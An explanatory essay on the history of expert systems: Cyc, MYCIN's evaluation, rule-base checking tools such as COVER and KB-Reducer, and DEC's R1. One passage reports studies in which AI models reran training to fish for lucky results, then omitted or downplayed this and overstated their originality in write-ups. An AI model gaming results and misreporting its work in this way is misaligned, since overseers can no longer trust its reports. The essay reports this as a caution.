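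By 2023 Lenat was proposing a different role for Cyc. He and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks, argued that developers train language models to produce plausible text, which is not always correct. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They thought one cause was that people rarely write down what everyone knows, so hardly any web page states, for example, that people believe cats can breathe.

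Lenat and Marcus proposed that Cyc check a language model's output, draw further conclusions from it, and generate true statements for training the model. The model would translate English into Cyc's formal language. When the Cyc team had GPT-3 translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris, the result looked nearly right at first, but it represented the date as the thing touching the object. Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts more easily than it could translate English by itself.

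The best example involved statistics rather than a language model. Databases of patients' genomes yield many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of which are noise. For each correlation, Cyc searched for a causal chain that might explain it. One chain linked a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. It also implied that patients would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in their records.

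The argument about unwritten common sense is weaker now, because current models routinely answer questions like the one about Romeo and learned to do so without Cyc. The case for an auditable chain of reasoning is stronger, because a model's fluent explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Lenat and Marcus suggest distrusting a model's claim when no logical argument supports it, but they admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough. If Cyc finds no argument for a claim, the claim may be false, or Cyc may not cover the subject. A user would need to know which, and MYCIN had the same problem.

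### Did brittleness sink the industry?

The people who sold expert systems mostly give reasons other than brittleness for why customers abandoned them. In the meeting transcribed in Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), founders, managers and observers of the industry discussed why it had declined and hardly mentioned brittleness.

Hardware is one common explanation. Many early systems ran on expensive workstations designed for the programming language Lisp, and *AI winter* dates the collapse of the market for those machines to 1987. Brad Allen, of the software company Inference, said that a commitment to particular hardware made changing direction very costly for a company. But Paul Harmon, who had published a newsletter about the industry, recalled that sales of tools for personal computers and mainframes faded around the same time. Buyers of those tools did not need a Lisp machine, so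 hardware costs cannot explain the whole decline.

Several speakers had struggled to get their software into customers' main computer systems. Feigenbaum said that research departments bought it readily, but the departments that ran a company's everyday computing would not take the risk. When he tried to move a system into regular use at Shell, the manager in charge thought he was crazy to want Lisp on the company's machine. Herb Schorr, formerly of IBM, described a company that had survived for about 30 years but still found it hard to connect its product to its customers' software.

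Haigh gives more weight to skills and maintenance. Companies that bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. Few companies could afford that, especially when a shortage of specialists was driving up wages. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time, but became standard for storing corporate data.

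Inflated expectations probably explain much of the timing. Feigenbaum had campaigned for public investment by warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. Allen recalled that government money distorted the first companies' view of their market. His company took in $1 million a month almost as soon as it shipped its product, but the buyers were early adopters, who then decided that the software was too expensive or that they could build their own. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the government programmes disappointed, the start-ups failed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. Haigh writes that this had happened by the end of the decade.

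The pioneers disagreed about the cause. Harmon said there had never been enough demand, but Lenat and others rejected this outright. Lenat blamed the tools, which were so complicated that customers began by turning off the best features. Feigenbaum quoted the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, who told him in 1987, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." They were all recalling these events 30 years later, and most of their companies had disappeared, so they may have preferred explanations that didn't blame the technology.

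Brittleness may still have mattered indirectly. Haigh, who was at the meeting, observed that companies had set out to sell a general-purpose engine but had mostly become service businesses in one field. An engine was of little use without rules, and rules written for insurance didn't help a hospital, whereas a database company could sell the same product to both. Feigenbaum wrote in his notes for the meeting that a broad system was not powerful enough and a narrow one had too few users.

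Narrow systems could still be very profitable. Denny Brown of Teknowledge described one that looked for fraud and mismanagement in car dealers' accounts. Shortly before its first trial, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the client $8 million. The developers then ran the unfinished system on that dealer's earlier accounts, and it found the problem in records from well before the bankruptcy. Rule systems also survived under the name "business rules". Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo had 300 people working on them. These systems are just as brittle, but they mostly encode procedures that a company has already written down, and the company largely decides which cases they cover. Brittleness therefore seems to have limited how large the industry could grow, but it does little to explain why sales collapsed when they did.

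### How learned models fail

A current language model would almost certainly tell a physician to rehydrate a cholera patient, because that advice appears repeatedly in medical texts. It could also answer questions about car dealers' accounts or *Romeo and Juliet*. Training on a large part of what people have written has done much more than Cyc did to solve the problem of narrow range, but learned models have weaknesses of their own.

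One reason learned systems fail outside their narrow range is that they rely on accidental patterns. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could identify which system an image came from almost perfectly, so it could score well partly by recognising the hospital. On new images from the same two systems, the network ranked a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one 93% of the time. At a third hospital, where conditions had changed and the shortcut no longer worked, this fell to 82%. The network was tiny by today's standards, and more varied data would have removed this particular shortcut. But training still rewards any pattern that predicts the right answer, even one unrelated to the disease.

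Language models can also face different conditions in use than in tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, therefore tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a smaller trial in February, AI had failed every task. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of general capability.

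The abilities of AI models are also uneven. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. In the same newsletter, the answer to whether AI could do Epoch's jobs is "not yet". People who excel at a difficult game are not necessarily good at office work either, but experience with people is less useful for guessing a model's strengths than for guessing another person's.

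The most detailed evidence comes from research tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a training technique that matched the gains of a recent human one they had never seen. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training.

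Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. The transcripts showed that both models recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but they concluded that a person would have to check everything the models reported.

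This was one task with one target, and newer models came closer to it. GPT-6 Astra did best, but its training data probably included the human method, and it rebuilt part of that method without acknowledgment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two other case studies that models now make progress when success is easy to verify but do worse on open-ended research questions.

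MYCIN's cholera advice and Sol's write-up both looked sound, and only someone who knew the subject or checked the details would have found the defect. But MYCIN's explanations could not misreport its reasoning the way Sol's write-up did, because the WHY command printed the rules the engine was using. Epoch's researchers had to compare the write-ups with the transcripts and results.

A language model's limits are also harder to identify than MYCIN's were. An engineer could search MYCIN's rules for fluid replacement, find nothing and add a rule. The engineer could also write a check that rejected every infection outside the blood and the meninges. A language model has no such list of rules. It will answer almost any question, and it may fail at one task even though it does similar tasks well. McCarthy thought MYCIN worked reasonably well for users who had common sense and understood its limitations,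 which its documentation could describe. The developers of a general model cannot write an equivalent description in advance, because they discover many of its limitations only by testing it.

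## How were rule bases checked for errors, and how many did the checks find?

Because the rules were text, a program could compare them with one another and look for mistakes without running any cases. According to Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, the first program to do this was probably the one the Stanford group wrote for ONCOCIN, its system for advising on cancer treatment. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), give two reasons for wanting such a program. The first is that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of mistakes. The second is that a new system may be unable to run even the simplest case until its builders have entered all the rules, whereas a checker can start on part of them.

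The ONCOCIN checker looked for four patterns. Two rules that apply in the same situation conflict if they reach different results and are redundant if they reach the same one. One rule subsumes another if both reach the same result but the other has extra conditions. A rule is missing if some situation calls for a conclusion and no rule supplies it.

To find these patterns, the program first grouped rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. For each group, it listed every condition the rules used, generated every possible combination of their values, and noted which rules applied to each.

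### The cytoxan table

In the published example, seven rules set the dose of cytoxan, a drug in the CVP combination. A system builder has added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether the change caused any problems. The rules depend on three factors: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough for an unreduced dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether this is the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. Each factor has two relevant values, so there are eight combinations.

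| Blood counts good enough? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that apply | Checker's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 (76 as default) | |
| No | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67 | Redundant |
| Yes | Yes | No | 76 as default | |
| No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | 82 (76 as default) | |
| No | No | Yes | 600 and 69 | Conflict |
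| Yes | No | No | 76 as default | |
| No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rules 667 and 67 are redundant because both give 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, reduced for the low blood counts. Rules 600 and 69 conflict because rule 600 gives the smaller of 250 milligrams and the previous dose, while rule 69 also reduces the dose for the low counts. Rule 82 gives the same dose as rule 600 to patients with good counts, so rule 600 looks like the mistake. The checker reported the conflict but could not identify which rule was wrong.

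No rule covers a patient with low counts who is not in the first cycle since radiation. For each gap like this, the program could draft a rule in English and leave the dose blank for the oncologist to fill in.

Rules 76 and 80 also give different doses in the same situation, but the program did not report a conflict between them because Rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN tries only after all the ordinary rules have failed. Even this first checker therefore had to account for how the inference engine chose between rules.

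### Which patterns were really errors

Suwa and colleagues consider only one of the three inconsistencies, conflict, certain to be an error. Later writers called all such suspicious patterns anomalies, whether or not they were errors, and called actual errors faults.

A redundant rule did no immediate harm in ONCOCIN, because the engine took the value from the first rule that succeeded and tried no others. It could cause errors later if somebody corrected one copy and forgot the other. In a system with certainty factors, a duplicate changes the answer immediately. If a rule that supports a diagnosis with strength 0.6 is entered twice, MYCIN's formula for combining evidence raises the strength to 0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84, even though the physician has supplied no new evidence.

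Subsumption can cause the same double counting, but the expert may have intended it, so that the narrower rule would add a little weight to the broader rule's conclusion.

Reports of missing rules needed the most judgement, because the checker assumed that every combination of values should have a rule. Some combinations never occur, such as a pregnant man or an alcoholic infant. Suwa and colleagues therefore wanted the program to display possible errors and let an expert pick out the real ones. One false alarm was still useful. The program had proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, and while discussing why it was meaningless, the team realised that several yes-or-no parameters would make more sense as different values of a single parameter.

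The checker also identified missing rules that the oncologist had overlooked. The engineers and oncologists found its tables much easier to follow than a list of rules, and the tables may have been as useful as the error reports.

### Following chains of rules

ONCOCIN's checker compared only rules in the same table, so it missed problems that arise only when several rules are chained together. Suppose one rule concludes that a professor has a doctorate, another that anyone with a doctorate is a graduate, and a third that a professor is a graduate. The third rule is redundant, but a checker can detect this only by chaining the first two.

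The tables could also become impossibly large. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, mention a rule base with 49 parameters, each with three possible values, for which a complete table would need 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 2.4 × 10²³. ONCOCIN's tables stayed manageable because its contexts divided the rules into small groups. But in two of the rule bases that Preece and his co-authors worked with, over 90% of the rules set the same parameter and would have gone into one table.

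Lockheed's CHECK, from the mid-1980s, compared the conditions and then the conclusions of every pair of rules, and recorded whether they were the same, different, overlapping or contradictory. A rule base of 500 rules has about 125,000 pairs, which is manageable. CHECK also recorded which conclusions served as conditions of other rules, so it could find loops, in which a conclusion depends on itself, and conclusions that led nowhere. It could not find a contradiction that emerged only at the end of two separate chains of rules.

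Lockheed then began a much more ambitious project, EVA, which ran from 1986 to 1993 and aimed to check any expert system in any language. EVA translated the rules into formal logic and passed them to a theorem prover. To test whether a rule was redundant, it removed the rule, assumed that the rule's conditions were true, and tried to derive the conclusion from the remaining rules. To look for contradictions, it took a pair of facts that could not both be true and tried to prove both, assuming whatever inputs it needed. If it succeeded, those inputs described a case in which the expert system would contradict itself. The published accounts of EVA contain only small invented examples, so there is little evidence of how well it handled large rule bases. Lockheed eventually stopped using it, partly because it was written in Prolog, which made it hard to move to other computers.

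### How KB-Reducer worked

Allen Ginsberg's KB-Reducer, developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, asked of every conclusion which facts a user would have to enter to produce it. Preece and his co-authors illustrate the method with five rules about a university:

1. A university member who is enrolled is a student.
2. A student without a bachelor's degree is an undergraduate.
3. A student with a bachelor's degree is a graduate student.
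4. Anyone who is enrolled and has no bachelor's degree is an undergraduate.
5. A university member who teaches is staff.

The engineer has also declared two combinations impossible: being both a student and staff, and being enrolled without being a university member.

KB-Reducer first sorts the rules into levels. Rules 1, 4 and 5 depend only on facts the user enters, so they are at level 0. Rules 2 and 3 use the conclusion of rule 1, so they are at level 1. If the rules contain a loop, the sorting fails, which reveals the loop.

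The program then works up from level 0 and collects, for each conclusion, the smallest sets of entered facts that lead to it. For "student", the set is {member, enrolled}. Rule 2 concludes "undergraduate" from "student" and "no degree", so the program replaces "student" with its set and gets {member, enrolled, no degree}. Rule 4 gives {enrolled, no degree} for the same conclusion. For "staff", the set is {member, teaches}.

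The program then only has to compare sets. Joining the sets for "student" and "staff" gives {member, enrolled, teaches}. The declarations don't forbid this combination, so the rules would classify someone who is enrolled and also teaches as both a student and staff. The engineer has declared that impossible, so KB-Reducer reports a potential contradiction. At a real university this person is probably a teaching assistant, in which case the declaration is wrong and the rules are fine.

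The program finds redundancy by looking for rules that contribute no set of their own to any conclusion. Rules 2 and 4 both lead to "undergraduate". Their two sets describe the same people, since everyone enrolled is a member, so the engineer can delete either rule but not both.

*Knowledge-Base Reduction* (Ginsberg, 1988) states that its method can in principle find every contradiction and redundancy in a rule base whose rules contain no variables. Any method that guarantees this will sometimes take impossibly long. Each entered fact may have to be true, have to be false or not matter, so *n* facts give up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 850 billion for only 25 facts.

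Ginsberg expected real rule bases to stay far below this limit, because reaching it would require someone to write rules that distinguished between all those combinations. On a rule base of 570 rules, KB-Reducer generated 35,000 sets in 10 hours on a workstation, without needing supervision. Boeing later extended the program to handle variables and equations and ran it on seven of its own systems. It found various faults, and none of the systems came near the worst case, but the developers still thought the program needed a great deal of computation. AT&T itself never put KB-Reducer into regular use.

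### Cheap checks first

Preece began COVER in Britain and continued it at Concordia University in Montreal with money from Bell Canada. It combined these methods, starting with those that needed the least computation. It first checked each rule on its own for problems such as a condition that nothing could satisfy, then compared pairs of rules, and finally traced whole chains. This order spared users a good deal of reading, because one duplicated rule makes every chain that passes through it look redundant.

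COVER also searched for missing rules without writing out a complete table. It checked only combinations of facts that the existing rules connected, starting with the smallest. If no rule covered people who do not teach, it reported that gap once, without also listing non-teachers with and without degrees. On the rule base with 49 parameters, which had 144 rules, COVER generated about 11,000 combinations instead of 2.4 × 10²³.

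Because of this shortcut, COVER may fail to detect that a rule about two facts is missing if the engineer never connected those facts in any rule. It would not have detected MYCIN's missing advice on cholera, for example. Preece regards this as a basic limit of all such programs, which examine only the rules and have no information about the world the rules describe.

### Knowledge that the checks needed

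A program can detect that "male" and "not male" contradict each other, but somebody has to declare that "male" and "pregnant" do. EVA therefore had two versions of each logical check, a weak one that needed no such declarations and a stronger one that used them.

In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal give an example from a NASA system that diagnosed faults in the manned manoeuvring unit, a jet-powered backpack for astronauts. One rule required a control labelled "aah" to be off and the gyro to be on. These two states could not occur together, so the rule could never apply, and the failure it was meant to diagnose might have gone unreported. The first condition should have been "on". COVER found the mistake only because the two states had been declared incompatible.

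Such declarations have to come from experts, so the knowledge acquisition bottleneck affected checking rule bases as well as building them. *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (Preece, Talbot and Vignollet) describes an attempt to collect declarations for GIBUS, a system that monitored satellite batteries. Two interviews of about four hours each with European Space Agency experts produced very little. The interviewers did not know the system well enough to ask the right questions, and the experts had forgotten many of the details since it was built.

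### Rules that worked as instructions

All these checks treat a rule as a statement that holds whenever its conditions do. Many working systems, including R1, used rules more like the steps of a program. Whether two such rules really conflict may depend on the order in which the engine reaches them, and the text of the rules does not show that order.

In a fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada, for example, one rule listed the circuit cards to replace when four particular warning lamps were lit. The next rule gave a slightly different instruction when three of those lamps were lit, regardless of the fourth. COVER reported that the second rule subsumed the first. Technicians still got the right advice, because the engine tried the rules in order and the more specific one came first. Preece and Shinghal argue that the designer made the system harder to maintain by hiding knowledge in the order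 of the rules. The second rule could have required the fourth lamp to be off, but this would have made the rules longer, and the system was left unchanged.

In the same system, COVER reported a missing rule for cases in which the technician had replaced a fuse that had not blown. Such cases never arose, because technicians replace only blown fuses.

Some researchers instead tried to prove that no sequence of rules could bring a system into a forbidden state. Such proofs suit rules that act as instructions, but they require a formal specification, which expert systems seldom had. Most published attempts dealt with toy problems such as noughts and crosses, and even those took a lot of work. Of the four approaches Preece lists, only one, from IBM, had succeeded on a system of industrial size.

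### Looking for faults in finished systems

In a 2001 review, Preece discusses five studies of how well checking and testing worked, and calls that number surprisingly small. In two, researchers looked for real faults in existing systems, and in the other three they planted faults and counted how many of those faults people or programs found.

The Concordia study applied COVER to five systems, including the NASA and Bell Canada ones. Although the developers had tested all five to their own satisfaction and delivered them, COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in every one. Preece's review gives figures for four of the systems, ranging from 10 anomalies in NASA's 105 rules to 66 in the 350 rules of DISPLAN, a British health-care planning system.

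Preece and Shinghal found that three kinds of these anomalies were often harmless: subsumed rules that the engine handled correctly, loops that the designers had intended, and "missing" rules for situations in which the system was meant to do nothing. The checks that needed the least computation, which looked at one rule at a time, were the most useful because they usually reported real errors.

One of DISPLAN's faults shows how such errors get into a system that once worked. A rule stated that a lucid patient has no problem with their mental state. Two others made it redundant by stating that assessing a lucid patient's mental state is irrelevant and that an irrelevant category presents no problem. Somebody had introduced the idea of irrelevant assessments without revising all the older rules to match. The same idea caused a contradiction in the rules for homeless patients, which concluded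 both that the patient was not going home and that the question of going home was irrelevant.

In the SRI study, John Rushby and Judith Crow compared manual testing with a simple rule checker on an aerospace system of 100 rules, and they also found real faults. But the system had a very simple structure, and nobody knew how many faults it contained, so they could not measure what share either method caught. The Concordia study has the same limitation.

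### Planting faults

At the University of Minnesota, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai planted faults in the specification, design and finished rules of a 41-rule system for manufacturing computer chips, so they knew how many there were to find. A simple checker that compared pairs of rules found 38% of the specification faults, 27% of the design faults and 19% of the faults in the finished rules. Tests designed to exercise the rules found 54%, 68% and 74% respectively, and tests based on what the system was supposed to do found 75%, 92% and 62%.

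The comparison behind these results put checking at a disadvantage. The system was so small that the researchers could test it exhaustively, which is rarely possible with an industrial system. Their checker was also about as basic as the one Stanford had built for ONCOCIN a decade earlier.

The SAIC study, done for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, compared checking tools with unaided reading of the rules. Its researchers planted faults in two nuclear power industry systems and asked groups of developers and domain experts to find them. Some groups used VERITE, an improved version of COVER, and others used MetaCheck, a more advanced tool that existed only as a simulation. Groups with either tool found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, in 18% less time and with half as many false reports. VERITE users found 59% of the faults and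 MetaCheck users found 69%, which implies that groups without a tool found about a third.

### The Savoie study

In the most informative experiment, at the University of Savoie in France, Preece and colleagues tried three tools on GIBUS, a 207-rule system that advised operators on the batteries of satellites in low orbit. If a battery discharges too far, it can produce hydrogen and in extreme cases destroy the satellite.

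People experienced in debugging expert systems independently planted a total of 77 faults in three copies of GIBUS, trying not to let what the three tools could do influence their choices. The researchers then ran each tool separately on each copy. SACCO looked for inconsistent and redundant rules. A second, very simple program looked for gaps by checking whether each parameter still served its expected role as an input, an intermediate result or a final conclusion. The third tool, SYCOJET, generated test cases that exercised up to 46% of the rules.

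Together, the tools led the researchers to 55 of the 77 faults, or 71%. In the worst of the three copies, the figure was just over 61%. SACCO found 30 faults, the completeness checker 26 and testing 25. Two or more tools found 24 of the 55 faults, and the other 31 were each found by only one, including 13 that only the completeness checker found.

The results depended heavily on the kind of fault:

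| Kind of fault | Planted | Found by at least one tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong value for an attribute | 14 | 13 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 |
| Whole rule deleted | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong, missing or extra condition | 13 | 8 |
| Typing or editing slip | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong, missing or extra conclusion | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 |

The last row is the most worrying because a rule with a wrong number in it usually fits with its neighbours as well as the correct rule did, so checks for consistency and completeness don't detect the error. If someone had typed 520 instead of 250 in ONCOCIN's rule 80, the checks would have found the same problems in the cytoxan table as before, and the patient would have received about twice the intended dose.

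Tests can catch wrong numbers, but only if they use the right input values. If a rule should apply below 3 volts and someone has typed 3.2, only a test case between 3 and 3.2 volts will expose the error. SYCOJET generated its test values at random and found the only wrong number that anyone caught.

Checking for consistency took much less time than testing. For each copy of GIBUS, SACCO ran for about 16 minutes, and a person needed only two hours to go through its reports because they identified the rule that contained the problem. The completeness checker finished in a second, but tracing its reports back to their causes took four hours. Preparing the tests took about two days of computing, on a machine that was slow even for the time, and interpreting the results took a person another two days.

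These figures exclude the time experts would have spent supplying declarations and correct answers. The researchers had no access to experts, so they treated the original GIBUS as correct. If SACCO reported an anomaly that was also in the original, they dismissed it as harmless. A developer would have no correct copy to compare with and would have to investigate each of those reports, so two hours is probably an underestimate. But an expert might also have suggested more realistic tests or recognised the cause of a failure sooner.

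Preece and colleagues note that their results for checking contradict Minnesota's. They attribute this partly to the size of the systems, since a larger rule base hampers testing more than consistency checking. SACCO was also a better checker than Minnesota's, even though the researchers could use only part of it because expert knowledge was scarce.

### Why developers rarely used the tools

In surveys from the early 1990s, developers said validation was one of their greatest difficulties, yet most relied on improvised methods. The most common method was inspection, in which someone read through the rules. Inspection did worst of the methods in the SAIC study.

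Preece and colleagues thought adoption was slow partly because developers had no evidence of which tool would help with which problem. Convenience probably mattered too. Many commercial packages for building expert systems lacked even the quick checks on individual rules, so developers had to find a separate program and often translate the rules into that program's language. The stronger checks required declarations from busy experts, and developers then had to sort real faults from harmless anomalies.

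The systems being checked were also changing, and Preece compares verifying them to trying to hit a moving target. By the early 1990s, developers were combining rules with objects, databases and conventional code, while most checkers still assumed a self-contained set of rules.

Even developers who trusted their test cases would have had good reason to check their rule bases. ScriptGen, which generated test cases for ONCOCIN, could miss an error when a redundant rule was present, so Preece recommends removing anomalies before testing.

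### What the numbers leave uncertain

These studies do not establish that checking tools generally find about 60% or 70% of the errors in a rule base. Each study used different tools on different systems, and Preece considers it almost impossible to combine their results. Three altered copies of GIBUS are too few for statistical confidence. All five studies also examined finished systems, nearly all purely rule-based, so they do not measure what developers might have gained by checking a design before writing the rules.

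Researchers planted the faults they thought plausible. It is hard to establish whether real faults occur in similar proportions, partly because, as Preece observes, knowledge engineers do not like to advertise their failures. If a third of the mistakes in a typical rule base were wrong numbers, the Savoie tools would do much worse on it than they did on GIBUS, where the share was about an eighth.

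Planting faults also requires a version of the system to treat as correct. In the Savoie study this was the original GIBUS, which its developers had already validated. If the battery experts had been wrong about how far a battery could safely discharge, all four versions would have contained the error, and it would have counted as a right answer.

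## What did tests against human experts show, and what did they miss?

A rule base can be free of contradictions and still give bad advice, so developers also compared their programs with human experts. The best-known comparison, published in 1979, tested MYCIN's advice on meningitis.

### MYCIN against nine prescribers

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested how well the program chose drugs for acute meningitis before the laboratory had identified the organism. A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. The researchers summarised each case up to the point where treatment began, then gave the summaries to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident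 and a medical student. The treatments that the hospital's doctors had given served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing who or what had written each one. For each case, each judge wrote down a preferred treatment and then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. Every prescriber therefore received 80 verdicts.

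| Prescriber | Acceptable verdicts out of 80 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Stanford specialists (five) | 50, 48, 46, 44 and 34 | 42.5% to 62.5% |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN came first, but its lead of two verdicts over the best specialist is too small to mean much on ten cases. The student's low score is more informative because it suggests that the test could distinguish good prescribing from bad. MYCIN also covered every organism that the doctors could have treated.

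The judges rejected the Stanford specialists' choices in 178 of 400 verdicts, or 44.5%. They also disagreed with one another. If all eight had agreed on every case, each total in the table would be a multiple of eight, but only three of the ten are. Much of the shortfall in MYCIN's 65% score came from differences of opinion among specialists, so the score does not mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time.

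Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, describes two possible gold standards for such a test. One is the objectively correct answer, which may become known only when a pathologist performs an autopsy or a mechanic takes an engine apart. The other is what experts say when they have the same information as the program. Rushby wanted developers to choose between them before building anything, and to set a realistic target. If experts agree with one another only 70% of the time, it makes no sense to require a program to agree with any one of them 90% of the time. Expert judges can also be slow. In an earlier evaluation of MYCIN, the team waited a year for all the judges to return their booklets.

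### Why no ward used it

No hospital ever adopted MYCIN. The test had left out most of what using it on a ward would have required. In the study, somebody had already examined the patient, picked out the relevant findings and written them up. On a ward, a doctor would have had to type in answers to MYCIN's questions, which could easily take half an hour. The program ran on a large shared computer with no connection to the hospital's records, and its rules covered only a few of the infections a doctor might see in a week.

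The team had deliberately put these matters off. According to Rushby, it wanted to establish that MYCIN's decisions were sound before asking whether doctors would accept the program. If doctors then rejected it, the team would know that bad medical advice was not the reason. This order was sensible, but it depended on a later trial in the clinic, which never took place. Preece concludes that the evaluation therefore missed the flaws that would have made MYCIN fail in use.

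A trial on the ward would also have needed a different measure, how well doctors prescribed with MYCIN's help, because the program was meant to advise them. A specialist who already scored 62.5% had little to gain from following its advice, but a resident at 45% might have gained a good deal. The study could not measure either effect because none of the human prescribers saw MYCIN's advice. Rushby mentions a belief among developers that people either follow such programs completely or ignore them. If so, a program designed to advise may in practice make the decision.

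### R1 and the last ten orders

DEC discovered the weaknesses of R1's acceptance test after putting the system to work. Under the original plan, R1 would configure 50 customer orders and a panel of 12 experts would examine the results. The developers would correct any mistakes and repeat the process with 50 new orders every three weeks until R1 was accurate enough.

In practice, each batch shrank to ten orders, simply the last ten that DEC had received. After five rounds, or 50 orders, the company judged R1 ready. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, R1 went into regular use in January 1980. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. Nobody knew whether the technicians who assembled the computers followed R1's detailed layouts.

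Some of those changes may have been matters of taste, since the experts on the panel had disagreed about how to configure a machine. But DEC was still paying someone to check the work that R1 was supposed to take over. DEC's own staff had to correct and extend the rules before the company could depend on them.

Many of the test orders were trivial, and nobody had looked for hard ones. McDermott later admitted that R1 was "still a very inexperienced configurer" after the test. A typical order had about 90 components, so the number of possible combinations was enormous. If one troublesome kind of order made up 2% of DEC's orders, even a random sample of 50 would include none of that kind 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

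The total of 50 also overstates how much the final version was tested. The developers corrected R1 between rounds, so each batch tested a slightly different program, and the last version was tested on only ten new orders. A program that fails on a quarter of all orders would still get all ten right in a random batch about 6% of the time. Rushby argues that DEC confused testing to improve a program with testing to decide whether to accept it.

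### What the program must do and must never do

A tester cannot report a failure if nobody has said what counts as one. Rushby observed that without written requirements, users might accept almost any output as reasonable and discover the error much later. He proposed separating the requirements that developers could state precisely from those they could not.

Service requirements include input and output formats, speed and the explanations a program must provide. Developers can specify and test these as they would for any other software. Competency requirements concern knowledge or skill, and Rushby divides them into two kinds. A desired competency requirement describes how well the system should perform, often vaguely, as in "at the level of competence of factory experts". A minimum competency requirement sets the worst performance allowed.

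His example is a program from his own institute, SRI, that planned how to load an army division's equipment onto transport aircraft. As in Preece's vehicle-loading example, the best plan was hard to define, but the limit on imbalance was precise. When a crew drops tanks by parachute, the load shifts inside the aircraft before each tank leaves, and the aircraft must stay balanced throughout. A second program can calculate the centre of gravity at every stage and reject any plan that exceeds the limits. No expert has to judge the plans, so developers can check as many as they like.

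Such a check covers only the dangers that somebody has listed. It would have been easy to test that MYCIN never recommended a drug to which the patient was allergic, but that test would not have exposed the advice on cholera. Preece describes a related method that prioritizes faults. Testers first interview experts about actions that could cause harm, such as opening a spacecraft's airlock without confirming that everyone inside is wearing a spacesuit. They look for those faults before moving on to essential functions, bad input and minor features.

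Desired competency is easier to test where engineers understand the underlying physics. To test a program that diagnoses electrical circuits, they can put a fault into a simulated circuit, give the resulting symptoms to the program and see whether it names the fault. They know the right answer in advance, and a computer can repeat the test thousands of times. Medicine had no comparable simulation, so developers went back to asking experts.

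### A simple formula as the opponent

Experts do not always set a high standard. From the 1950s, psychologists compared the judgements of experts, mainly in medicine, with linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a weight and add up the results. Rushby cites a study by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan that examined predictions of students' grades at the University of Oregon. The figures are correlations with the students' actual grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

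| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
| --- | --- |
| Expert judges | 0.37 |
| Formula fitted to the judges' own predictions | 0.43 |
| Formula with random weights | 0.51 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Formula fitted to the actual grades | 0.69 |

The formula was fitted only to the judges' opinions, yet it predicted better than they did. People weigh the same information differently from one case to the next, and the formula removes that inconsistency. The random weights were random only in size, and each had the right sign, so a better examination mark always raised the prediction.

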